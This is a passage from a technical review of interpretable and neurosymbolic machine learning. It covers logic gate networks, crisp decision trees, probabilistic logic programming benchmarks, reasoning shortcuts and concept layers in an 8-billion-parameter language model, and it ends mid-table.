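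Graf and Emami warn that the nearest crisp rule is generally not a good choice. A counterexample from Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, shows why. Suppose a model has 100 gates that can each be on or off, its output is the number of gates that are on, and the correct answer is 5. The soft model can set every gate to 5 percent on, which adds up to exactly 5. Rounding each gate to its more likely state switches them all off, so the output drops to 0, even though a crisp model with any five gates on would give the correct answer.

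Gerlach proves that the loss from rounding can stay just as large however certain the gates become. With 10,000 gates in the same example, each gate is 99.95 percent off, yet rounding still gives 0 instead of 5. In one image network, a gate's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the damage from rounding it (0.05 to 0.37, depending on the layer). An estimate based on the gradient of the loss correlated much more strongly (0.74 to 0.99).

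Integer programming avoids this by using the relaxed solution only as a bound, since no crisp solution can beat the best relaxed one. The standard method, branch and bound, takes one undecided choice, such as whether gate 1 is on, and solves the relaxed problem again for each answer. If the bound for one answer is worse than a crisp solution already found, the method discards everything that follows from that answer. When nothing is left to explore, the best crisp solution found is optimal.

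Unlike branch and bound, training a soft tree does not search among crisp trees. It also gives no valid bound, because gradient descent may not have found the best soft tree. But branch and bound can take exponentially long in the worst case, so it would not be an easy fix for a model with thousands of gates.

Gerlach considers an alternative that takes less computation. It fixes the gates one at a time, choosing the function with the lowest expected loss for each. Calculating the expected loss exactly means averaging over every possible way to complete the rest of the network. A quick approximation was unreliable for choosing functions but more useful for deciding when to make a gate crisp during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, using it for timing raised one network's accuracy to 66.3 percent, compared with 64.6 percent for rounding at the end. But making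 all the gates crisp at once, partway through training, gave 66.4 percent. Giving the model some training in its crisp form seems to matter most.

### Trees that are crisp from the start

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method for learning controllers. SYMPOL trains an ordinary decision tree, in which each test compares a single input with a single threshold. The tree makes crisp decisions throughout training. To get a gradient, SYMPOL uses a straight-through estimator, which treats each crisp step as smooth during the backward calculation. The gradient is only approximate, but the tree doesn't need to be rounded afterwards.

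The table gives average rewards on five standard control tasks, with higher numbers being better.

| Task | Crisp tree (SYMPOL) | Soft tree | Soft tree after rounding | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −80 | −77 | −205 | −72 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −124 | −221 | 241 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 94 | −4 | −10 | 95 |
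| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −310 | −1,343 | −191 |

Rounding the soft tree lowers its score on every task, from perfect to poor on the first. The crisp tree avoids that loss and comes close to the ordinary network on three of the tasks, but it is far behind on the spacecraft. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be ideal where physical relationships matter. Tests on one input at a time can only divide the space of situations into boxes, so the tree needs many tests to approximate a rule such as "brake if speed is greater than height". Cooling a house also involves such relationships, for example between the indoor and outdoor temperatures.

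Crisp trees are also unstable to train, because changing the test at the top can send every example down a different path. SYMPOL compensates by gradually increasing the experience it collects before each round of training, until it collects 128 times as much as at the start.

The trees are small enough to read, with about 50 nodes on average after pruning, roughly half of them tests and half actions. Marton and colleagues trained one to cross a small grid with lava in it, and it reached the goal every time. When they read the tree, they saw that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava, and had no test for the goal. They predicted that it would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and it did. When they retrained it with random positions, it did test for the goal. An ordinary network made the same mistake, but the mistake was not visible in its weights.

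This is good evidence that people can use a tree of 50 nodes, but we can infer little from it about much larger trees, since none of the five control tasks has more than eight inputs. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still evaluates SYMPOL as a way to learn small, interpretable trees.

### More conditions without more weights

There are 161,700 ways to choose three conditions from 100, and a method that gives every combination its own weight soon runs out of memory. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, put the weights on the conditions instead. A rule with three places then needs 100 weights for each place, or 300 in total. For two places, the soft rule is

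(*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + …) × (*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)

where the *P*s are the truth values of the conditions, and the weights in each bracket add up to 1. When one weight in each bracket reaches 1, the result is an ordinary AND.

The places in a rule are weighted independently, so conditions from different rules get mixed while the weights are still undecided. Suppose "hot AND cheap" and "humid AND occupied" would both work, and training is halfway between them. Multiplying out the brackets gives a quarter each of "hot AND cheap", "hot AND occupied", "humid AND cheap" and "humid AND occupied". Half of this mixture is unwanted rules, so it doesn't mean much until the weights settle.

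Differentiable logic machines also use first-order logic, which has rules about objects in general. One example in the paper defines *X* as even if it is zero or comes two after an even number. Such a rule is the same length whether it applies to ten numbers or ten thousand, so a problem can include more objects without needing longer rules. Zimmer and colleagues report that their method beat the other interpretable methods they tested on success rate, computing time and memory, and that it produced readable programs for tasks as complex as finding a path.

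### Circuits with millions of gates

Differentiable logic gate networks are by far the largest logical models that gradient descent has trained. Each gate has two inputs and learns which logical function to apply to them. Two yes-or-no inputs have four possible combinations, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions to choose from, including AND, OR and "ignore the second input". During training, a gate computes a blend of all 16:

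output = *q*₁*g*₁(*a*, *b*) + *q*₂*g*₂(*a*, *b*) + … + *q*₁₆*g*₁₆(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, the *g*s are relaxed versions of the functions, and the *q*s are learned shares that add up to 1. After training, each gate keeps the function with the largest share. Each class has its own group of gates in the last layer, and the network assigns an image to the class whose group has the most gates switched on.

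The first version, in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), reached 51 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 48,000 gates. Even with 5 million gates, networks of this kind reached only 62 percent. Their random wiring made it hard to detect patterns such as edges, and they worked well only up to about six layers. With random initial shares, each gate passed back only a tenth to a fifth of the training signal it received.

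Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, addressed both problems. They slid small trees of gates across the image, so that the same gates look for the same pattern everywhere. They also started each gate with a 90 percent share for simply passing on its first input, which keeps the signal alive until the gate learns something better. Without this second change, the accuracy of one network fell from 85 to 76 percent. Their results on CIFAR-10, all measured after rounding, were:

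| Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 60.4% |
| 3.1 million | 71.0% |
| 16 million | 80.2% |
| 28.9 million | 85.0% |
| 61 million | 86.3% |

For circuits of this type, Graf and Emami were therefore too pessimistic in worrying that gradient descent would fail on large rule sets. But the gains shrink, and the last doubling in size added only 1.3 percentage points.

The discretization gap is also a smaller obstacle than it used to be. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) studied the older, randomly wired networks, where rounding could lower accuracy by 3 percentage points and the gap grew with depth. Almost half of the gates had never converged on one function, and their 16 shares were about as spread out as before training. Rounding such a gate means picking a function whose share is barely larger than the others.

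Their remedy is to add random noise to a gate's scores at each step and run only the highest-scoring function. A gate that is 60 percent AND and 40 percent OR then behaves as a plain AND in about 60 percent of steps and as a plain OR in the rest, so the gates after it never receive a value like 0.4. The backward calculation still uses the smooth version. This cut the gap by 98 percent, left no gates undecided, and reached the old method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster, though that accuracy was still below 60 percent. The gap measures only how much worse the crisp network is than the soft one, so it can be small even when both perform poorly.

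In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that randomly wired networks gain little from extra layers, even when the training signal stays strong. They attribute this to early gates feeding nearly all the outputs, so that corrections from different outputs dilute or cancel each other. In their design, each gate takes one input from its predecessor in the previous layer and the other directly from the image. Accuracy then keeps rising up to 150 layers on three image datasets. Training uses the discrete circuit throughout, so no accuracy is lost to rounding.

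Widening the networks creates a different problem, as the added gate trees turn out much like the existing ones (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*). The paper compares trees by counting the truth-table entries in which their gates differ. As the width went from 128 to 512, the average difference fell from 3.05 entries to 1.86, and accuracy levelled off.

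Choosing which group of gates to use based on each image made the trees more varied and raised accuracy, but these networks remained weak on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy rose from 10.6 to 13.4 percent. Adding depth didn't help in this design. Park and colleagues write that logic gate networks are still less accurate than ordinary networks, and that building them at the size of a large language model remains difficult.

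Better wiring can also make a circuit smaller. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) let each gate learn where its inputs come from instead of fixing the connections at random. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a single layer of 8,000 gates reached 98.45 percent accuracy, while networks with fixed wiring needed 384,000 gates for about the same result. This may be the most encouraging of the new results for readability, because it suggests that much of the size of earlier circuits came from bad wiring rather than the difficulty of the task.

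### Whether anyone can read the circuits

A logic network is easy to read when it has few gates and meaningful inputs. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) describes small networks that compare each input with a threshold to get a yes or no, combine the answers with logic gates, and add up the results. A person can extract the rules directly from these networks. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that learn IF-THEN rules from tables of data, including medical and industrial examples. The columns in these tables already have names, so a rule that combines two columns means something to a person who knows the field.

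Pixels don't have names in this sense, as the network with 8,000 gates illustrates. Each of the ten digits has 800 gates, and each gate checks a condition on two pixels, such as "this one is dark and that one is not". The network picks the digit with the most conditions met. This procedure takes a minute to understand and describes exactly what the network does. But at ten seconds per gate, reading all the conditions would take 22 hours, and the reader would probably still not know why these pairs of pixels distinguish a four from a nine.

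The 150-layer networks are readable in a different way, because each output comes from its own chain of gates and each gate brings in one more piece of the image. A chain might begin with one pixel, switch to yes if a second pixel is dark, switch back to no if a third is light, and so on. An and colleagues found that trained chains mostly keep their current value from one gate to the next, which would make them shorter to describe. A patient person could follow one chain from start to finish, but the network's answer depends on a vote among all of them.

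Nobody could do the same with 61 million gates. Looking at one gate per second would take almost two years. The built-in semantics also specify only each gate's operation, not what its inputs represent. Most gates take their inputs from other gates, so a reader who learns that one computes "*a* AND NOT *b*" still has to find out what *a* and *b* stand for, which may mean tracing them back through 20 layers. Working out what these intermediate values represent is much like post-hoc interpretation of an ordinary network, although it helps that every part is exact.

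Most of this research is also not aimed at readability. Computer chips consist of logic gates, so a trained circuit can run directly on hardware, and Petersen and colleagues classify a handwritten digit in about five nanoseconds. Researchers mainly report accuracy, speed and the number of gates. Training for short circuits with recognisable intermediate values might make the results easier to read, but possibly also less accurate.

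Another approach is to leave the large model as it is and extract a small circuit for one task. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) converts every block of a trained attention network, the type behind current language models, into logical rules that can run in its place. The circuit can be small because a single task uses only a small part of the network. But it imitates the original only where the original is right, and answers the remaining cases using what it learned from those. This may make it a better model for the task, but it also makes it a poor explanation of the original's mistakes, which are often what people most want to understand.

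*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method first learns a logical circuit, in stages that each correct the previous ones, and then builds a neural network from it. The network and the circuit agree on every yes-or-no input, so there is no discretization gap, and it is clear what each part of the network does. But this match doesn't guarantee that the circuit is right about cases missing from the training data, which depends on further assumptions. The hand-written cooling rule had the same limitation, since it wasted power in cool months even though anyone could read it.

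## Can probabilistic logic be computed when there are many variables?

When people already know the rules, a model only has to learn to recognise the symbols in those rules. It can then compute exact probabilities with as many as a thousand variables if the problem breaks into small steps, as addition does. Exact methods fail on other problems with fewer than a hundred variables. Researchers then have to approximate, which can reduce accuracy or produce answers that break the rules. Even when the calculation is exact, the symbols may not mean what their names suggest.

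### Learning from answers alone

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), the standard early system, combines neural networks with a language for probabilistic logic. A neural network takes an image and outputs a probability for each symbol, such as each digit from 0 to 9. A logic program then computes the probability of the final answer. Training can use only final answers as labels, such as the sum of the digits in two images. A person usually writes the rules and training changes only the neural network, whereas in logical neural networks training adjusts the rules.

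Suppose two images show a 5 and an 8, and the label is 13. The network gives the first image a 60 percent chance of being a 5 and 40 percent of being a 6. It gives the second 70 percent for an 8 and 30 percent for a 7. Two combinations add up to 13, so the probability of the right answer is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

Training adjusts the network to raise this number. The number's slope is 0.7 with respect to the probability of a 5 and 0.3 with respect to the probability of a 6, so gradient descent pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 5, even though nobody labelled it as a 5.

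The general formula is

*P*(answer) = Σ *p*₁(*x*₁) × *p*₂(*x*₂) × … × *p*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where each *x* is the value of one symbol, each *p* is the network's probability for that value, and the sum runs over all assignments of values for which the rules give that answer. This is weighted model counting, "model" being the logicians' word for an assignment that satisfies the rules. The multiplication assumes that the network's uncertainty about one symbol is independent of its uncertainty about the others.

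Counting in this way removes the ambiguity of soft logic, so a reader can take the written rules literally. If "hot" has the value 0.5, the soft OR from the first section gives "hot OR not hot" a value of 0.75. Weighted model counting gives 1, because it adds up both cases. Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI* that probabilities preserve all the equivalences of ordinary logic, which fuzzy truth values don't.

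The disadvantage is the size of the sum, since *n* yes-or-no symbols have 2ⁿ assignments. Weighted model counting is #P-hard in general. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, while those in the better-known class NP involve deciding whether at least one exists. Counting is at least as hard, because a count also shows whether there is a solution, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Training makes this worse, because the network's probabilities keep changing and every example needs a new count. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that estimating the gradient can be intractable too, although it becomes tractable during training.

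### Adding two long numbers

The standard test of these systems is to add two *N*-digit numbers given images of their digits. With 2*N* images, plain enumeration covers 10²ᴺ assignments, which is 100 for *N* = 1 and 100 million for *N* = 4. Knowing the sum reduces the number of possible assignments, but too many remain when *N* is large. Van Krieken and colleagues count 64 ways to reach 135 with two two-digit numbers, and around 10¹⁵ ways to reach a typical sum of two 15-digit numbers.

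Children learn a much faster method, which is to go column by column and carry. Take 28 + 35 = 63. The right-hand column has 100 possible pairs of digits, and only those whose sum ends in 3 fit the label. The next column doesn't depend on which pair it was, only on whether there was a carry. So the program can add up the probabilities of the fitting pairs into two totals, one with a carry and one without, and forget everything else. For each column it computes

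*A*′(*c*′) = Σ *A*(*c*) × *p*(*d*) × *q*(*e*), over all *c*, *d*, *e* with *d* + *e* + *c* = *s* + 10*c*′

Here *A*(*c*) is the probability that all columns so far match the label and pass on the carry *c*, and *A*′(*c*′) is the new total for the carry *c*′. The network's probabilities for the two digits *d* and *e* are *p* and *q*, and *s* is the digit of the sum in this column. Ten values of *d*, ten of *e* and two of *c* make 200 cases per column. For *N* = 4, this takes 800 steps instead of 100 million, and the result is still exact.

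De Smet and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *A Fast Convoluted Story*, sped up the additions with the fast Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing algorithm, and trained a model on 50-digit numbers in 12 minutes. DeepProbLog exceeded the 24-hour limit at four digits, even though every system used the version with a carry. Writing the rules in a convenient form may not be enough, because the software also has to exploit the structure of the problem.

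In *DeepProofLog*, Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025) reached 500 digits, or a thousand images per sum, in just under eight hours. They used dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and reuses the result. They say the field's standard benchmarks can be encoded with a manageable number of states, although they are often thought to need a huge search. However, the probabilities in *DeepProofLog* describe how likely a prover is to take each step in a proof, rather than how likely a statement is to be true.

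Accuracy at these sizes is low, at 43 percent for 50 digits and 6 percent for 500, because of misread digits rather than faulty logic. A single misread digit is normally enough to make a sum wrong. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) gives the maximum accuracy for a network that reads 99 percent of digits correctly as 0.99²ᴺ, which is 92.3 percent for *N* = 4, and its own system reached 92.0 percent. To get 6 percent of the 500-digit sums right, a network has to read about 99.7 percent of digits correctly.

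Sudoku is much harder than addition, even though a 9 × 9 grid has only 81 cells, compared with 1,000 digits in the longest sums. In the usual test, a model must classify a grid of handwritten digits as a valid or invalid Sudoku, and exact methods run out of time on 9 × 9 grids. A program that goes through the grid row by row can't summarize the earlier rows with a single carry, as it can in addition, because it has to store which digits each column has already used. After four rows, there are 126 possible sets of used digits for each of the nine columns, and the program must keep track of their combinations.

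Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Casper*, give a formula that makes this precise for a related problem, preparing a set of rules so that a program can always find values that satisfy them. The number of steps grows as

(*r* + *n*) × *k*ʷ⁺¹

where *r* is the number of rules, *n* the number of variables and *k* the number of values each can take. The exponent *w* is the largest number of earlier variables that any one variable is tied to, directly or through later variables. With ten values per variable and *r* + *n* = 1,000, a width of 2 gives a million steps and a width of 10 gives 100 trillion. Doubling the number of rules and variables only doubles the cost if the width stays the same. The structure of a problem therefore matters more than its size.

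### Compiling the rules into a circuit

DeepProbLog and many later systems do the hard part of the counting only once, by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The compiler first rewrites the rules so that the two sides of each OR can't both be true and the two sides of each AND have no variables in common. It can then replace each OR with an addition and each AND with a multiplication. For example, if "hot" has a probability of 0.7 and "occupied" 0.6, adding them would give "hot OR occupied" a probability of 1.3. Rewriting the rule as "hot OR (not hot AND occupied)" gives the correct value, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. A single pass through the circuit then gives the exact probability, and a backward pass gives the gradient.

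However, the compilation may take exponential time, and the circuit may be exponentially large. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits for addition with 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. The column method needs only about 600 steps for three digits, but it calculates the probability of one given sum. The circuit has an output for every possible sum.

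Maene and colleagues' method, KLay, makes such circuits run faster by arranging the nodes in layers so that a graphics processor can compute a whole layer at once. A circuit with about a million nodes, for finding paths on a 12 × 12 map, took 11.5 seconds per training step with the usual method and 1.6 milliseconds with KLay, a speed-up of about 7,000 times. However, KLay only helps once somebody has built the circuit. When Jiao and colleagues ran it on four-digit addition, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

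*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that avoids building the whole circuit by filling in one symbol at a time and checking whether the remaining symbols can still affect the result. If the label is 63 and the last digits are 8 and 4, no choice of the other two digits can give the right sum, so the program discards all 100 combinations together. This method allowed training with exact probabilities on four-digit numbers, while DeepProbLog finished only the two-digit task under the same conditions. At eight digits, the exact method also ran out of time.

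The search can also stop early and still bound the probability. Suppose it has found assignments with a total probability of 0.5 that give the right answer and others with a total of 0.3 that don't. The true probability then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so an estimate of 0.6 is off by at most 0.1. On four-digit numbers, stopping early cut the time per example from 6.1 to 0.27 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 83.2 to 82.7 percent.

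But accuracy falls sharply when the time limit drops below a threshold. On 4 × 4 Sudokus, it was 82 percent with 0.07 seconds per example and 53 percent, barely better than guessing, with 0.06. With a network that had already learned to read digits, the method reached 76 percent on 9 × 9 Sudokus, the best result in the comparison.

### Approximating without bounds

Scallop, a programming language described in *Scallop* (2023), can keep only the few most likely ways of reaching an answer. This works well when the network is fairly confident. At the start of training, however, every digit is about equally likely, so each of the six ways to make 13 from two digits has a probability of about 0.01. Keeping three gives a total probability of about 0.03 instead of 0.06, and the other three don't contribute to the gradient. The user chooses how many to keep, but doesn't know how large the error will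 be.

A-NeSI, the system of van Krieken and colleagues, trains a second neural network to do the counting. A program can generate the training data by making up probabilities for the digits, drawing digits from them and adding these up. The second network learns to predict the sum from the probabilities, and the gradient passes through it to the network that reads the images. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits, but errors in the second network bias the gradient. On 30 × 30 maps, A-NeSI found the path with the lowest total weight only 17 percent of the time. When van Krieken and colleagues added an unbiased but noisy estimate of the gradient, six of ten runs scored above 93 percent and the other four got stuck at around 25 percent.

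*EM-NeSy* (2026) likewise finds that learning depends strongly on the quality of the approximation. On the addition task, training on only the most likely assignment often got stuck in poor solutions.

Jiao and colleagues compared several systems on addition with a limit of 24 hours. The figures are the percentage of correct sums:

| System | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLay (exact) | out of time | out of time | out of time |
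| Scallop (most likely ways only) | 92.3 | out of time | out of time |
| A-NeSI (second network) | 92.6 | 75.9 | out of time |
| DeepProofLog (sampled proofs) | 93.5 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepProofLog (exact) | 94.0 | 80.8 | 37.8 |

With 100 digits, the sampling version of DeepProofLog still finishes but learns nothing useful, while the exact version, which exploits the carry, gets more than a third of the sums right. Approximation is therefore a poor substitute when a problem has structure that an exact method can exploit.

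For problems without a convenient structure, sampling may still be the best option. Jiao and colleagues also used it to complete knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as who is whose uncle. For a set of family relations, their system evaluated about 12,000 instances of rules, compared with 181,000 for a method that lists them up to three steps deep. It also produces a readable proof for each answer. On a larger graph of word meanings, its ranking score was 0.834, against 0.833 for the ordinary model it builds on. The system starts from that model's scores and adjusts them, so the proof can't explain the whole result, although Jiao and colleagues call the system fully interpretable.

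### Whether the answers still obey the rules

Answers based on approximate probabilities can still obey the rules. A-NeSI can take the most likely digits and add them with ordinary arithmetic, so the answer is always the sum of the digits it read. With 15-digit numbers, about 76 percent of these sums were correct. When the second network predicted the sum directly, only 55 to 62 percent were correct, because it hadn't fully learned to add. Van Krieken and colleagues also describe an optional filter that sets the probability of impossible values to zero. For example, if two digits add up to 13, the first can't be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Someone has to design such a filter for each problem.

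The guarantee is harder to keep when the network predicts the answer itself, such as a path across a map, and the rules determine which answers are valid. Konathala and colleagues tested this on maps from the computer game Warcraft. On 30 × 30 maps, the older exact methods ran out of time. The approximate methods that finished produced a connected path to the goal in about 6 percent of cases, no better than an ordinary network.

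The paper's own method, CASPER, produced a valid path every time. It sets the variables one at a time, and if the network's preferred value would break a rule, it switches to the most likely permitted one. Suppose a network gives a thermostat 50 percent for "off", 30 for "low" and 20 for "high", but the rules permit only "low". CASPER raises "low" to 40.5 percent and lowers "off" to 39.5, which makes "low" the most likely value. It prepares the rules beforehand so that an early choice never leaves a later variable without a permitted value.

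A valid path isn't necessarily optimal, and only 12 percent of CASPER's paths on the large maps were. On 12 × 12 maps it found the optimal path 79 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary network. When Konathala and colleagues added CASPER to a network only after training, they still got nearly all of this gain. When they trained with CASPER and then removed it, the gain disappeared, so the network hadn't learned to follow the rules on its own.

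### Right answers with wrong symbols

These guarantees cover only the logic. A model can give the right answer and satisfy every rule while assigning the wrong symbols to its input. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. It differs from concept leakage, in which a symbol's value carries extra information.

Suppose the training data consist of two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with the digits as images. A network could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Both sums come out right and every digit is wrong. There are ten ways to split 9 between the first two digits and six ways to split 5 between the others, so 60 readings fit the data. More sums rule out most of them:

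| Training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| The same, plus 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| The same, plus 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 |

If the data include every pair of digits and the network reads each image separately, no shortcut remains. A network that sees both images together can swap the two digits and still get every sum right. Adding a subtraction task would solve this problem, because the sum and the difference together determine both digits.

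There are more shortcuts when more situations call for the same answer. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car always acts correctly as long as the network outputs neither label when neither is present and at least one label otherwise. The car has to stop in three situations (a pedestrian, a red light, or both), and the network can give any of the three corresponding outputs in each, so 3³ = 27 ways of labelling the situations fit the data, and only one is correct. With a third reason to stop, such as a closed barrier, there are 7⁷ = 823,543 ways. These counts assume that the network can learn a separate response to each combination, so they are upper limits for networks with less freedom.

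A shortcut can become dangerous when the rules change. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes an autonomous ambulance that reuses the car's symbols but has an extra rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance won't stop for them in an emergency. The car's explanations were already wrong under the original rules, since they would list a red light as the reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian.

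Training on emergencies from the start removes most of these shortcuts. If, in an emergency, the car must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, only four of the 27 ways of reporting still fit. They differ only in whether the network reports a red light when there is also a pedestrian, which never affects the decision. Adding rules can therefore make symbols more reliable, but only if the rules make different symbols lead to different answers.

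A network that takes a shortcut can reach the same minimum of the loss as one that reads the symbols correctly, so better accuracy doesn't prevent shortcuts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) worked out this link between shortcuts and the loss formally in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. Test data that resemble the training data can't expose the problem either.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols, but labels are expensive. The Sudoku results give a rough idea of how much labels might help. A-NeSI's accuracy on 9 × 9 grids rose from 62 to 72 percent when it started with a network that could already read digits. Some of this gain may come from easier training rather than fewer shortcuts.

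Remedies that need less labelling tend to be only partly effective. One requires the model to reconstruct the image from its symbols, which stops it from giving two different digits the same name. In the example above, this rules out only two of the six possible readings. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which tie each symbol to typical examples of it. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that doesn't need a lot of labelling.

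They also discuss making models aware of their shortcuts instead of removing them, for example by training several networks and comparing how each classifies the same input. If three networks all get the sums right but classify one image as a 4, a 7 and a 2, a person can at least tell that the training data don't determine which digit it is.

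## Concept layers in language models of up to 8 billion parameters

Concept layers work in a language model with 8 billion parameters, where they make up only about 4 percent of the model. It is less clear that larger models with such layers are easier to interpret. Guide Labs' four measures improved with scale in its small models, but some got worse while the company trained its largest one. Concept layers also explain only the last step of the computation, in which the model turns concepts into scores for words.

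### Concept bottlenecks and concept leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020 for classification models. The model first estimates the concepts, then combines the estimates into a prediction. The original version used a weighted sum for this second step. The training data need labels for both the concepts and the final answer, and each set of labels has its own loss.

The cooling controller with a camera, for example, might compute

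score = 2 × (someone is home) + 1.5 × (sun on the windows) − 2

and turn the cooling on if the score is positive. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 1, so the cooling runs. A person who knows that the house is empty can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the score to −0.8 and turns the cooling off.

Concept leakage is possible because the estimates are fractions, and small differences between them can carry extra information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose a language model gives it a value of 0.90 in articles about men's matches and 0.95 in articles about women's. A reader would take both as a yes, but the second stage can use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". The name is therefore incomplete, but the arithmetic still correctly gives the effect of changing the value.

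Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the second stage on the true labels instead of the first stage's estimates. These labels are all 0 or 1, which leaves no room for hidden information. However, true labels are unavailable once the model is in use, so the second stage then receives fractional estimates, which were absent from its training data.

Language models also pose the problem that no list of concepts covers everything in a text. Concept bottleneck generative models, introduced in 2024, therefore added a second, unlabeled set of concepts. Steerling-8B builds on that design.

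### How Steerling-8B works

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. An automated process produced its 33,732 labels. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages of text. Software then grouped the tags by meaning, dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and a language model named the groups. Finally, a smaller network labelled all the training text, about 11 billion passages. Nearly all the labels are topics, but a few describe things like tone. In a small blind test, people rated the machine-written names somewhat higher than names other people had suggested for the same concepts.

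The main body of the model is a transformer, which turns the text at each position into a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes this list straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*

Here *k* comes from the 33,732 known concepts and *u* from 101,196 unknown concepts, whose meanings emerge during training. The residual *r* is what is left over. Each concept has a fixed direction, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The model computes *k* by multiplying each known concept's direction by its activation and adding the results. The final version uses only the 32 known and 128 unknown concepts with the highest activations at each position.

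The output layer has a list of weights *W*_y for each candidate word *y*. It multiplies the hidden state by these weights, so the word's score splits in the same way:

score(*y*) = *k* · *W*_y + *u* · *W*_y + *r* · *W*_y

A concept's contribution to a word's score is exactly its activation times the match between its direction and the word's weights. If "state elections" has an activation of 0.7 and a match of 3.0 with "vote", it adds 2.1 to the score of "vote".

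But the exactness guarantees less than it seems to. The residual is defined as *h* minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to *h*, even if the concepts mean nothing. The split is informative only if the concepts fit their names and the residual is small. Training encourages this with four losses, which count equally:

- The language loss measures how well the model predicts missing words.
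- The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its activations *a* at each position into 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)… For activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.64.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between *u* and what the correctly labelled concepts leave unexplained. It trains the unknown concepts to fill that gap.
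- The independence loss penalises covariance between *k* and *u*, which discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones already encode.

To limit leakage, training also uses Koh and colleagues' remedy of replacing the known concepts' activations with the true labels, always at first and later half the time. In a test on a smaller model, reducing this share to zero left the benchmark scores unchanged but lowered the rating for how well concepts matched their names from 3.7 to about 2.6 on a five-point scale.

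*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual. Every score came from concepts alone, which is better for transparency. But when Madsen and colleagues compared the two versions in a smaller model, the one without a residual was worse at predicting text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a story, it scored about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with the residual and 25 percent for guessing. They kept the residual for this reason.

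They also write that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction. But a space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and the model has almost 135,000 concepts. Most of the directions must therefore overlap with others, so pushing the hidden state towards "state elections" also pushes it slightly towards or away from other concepts.

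### What the layer costs

To measure the interpretability tax, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two predict the next word, as most language models do. The other two are diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in blanked-out words in blocks of 64 word pieces. One family of each kind has a concept layer and the other doesn't. For each of four compute budgets, the researchers trained four to six model sizes, giving the smaller models more text, and estimated which size would reach the lowest loss. They then fitted a scaling law to these lowest losses:

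lowest loss = *a* × *C*^α

where *C* is compute and α is a negative exponent. A separate fit estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The brackets give 90 percent intervals.

| Family | Exponent α | Loss that would remain |
|---|---|---|
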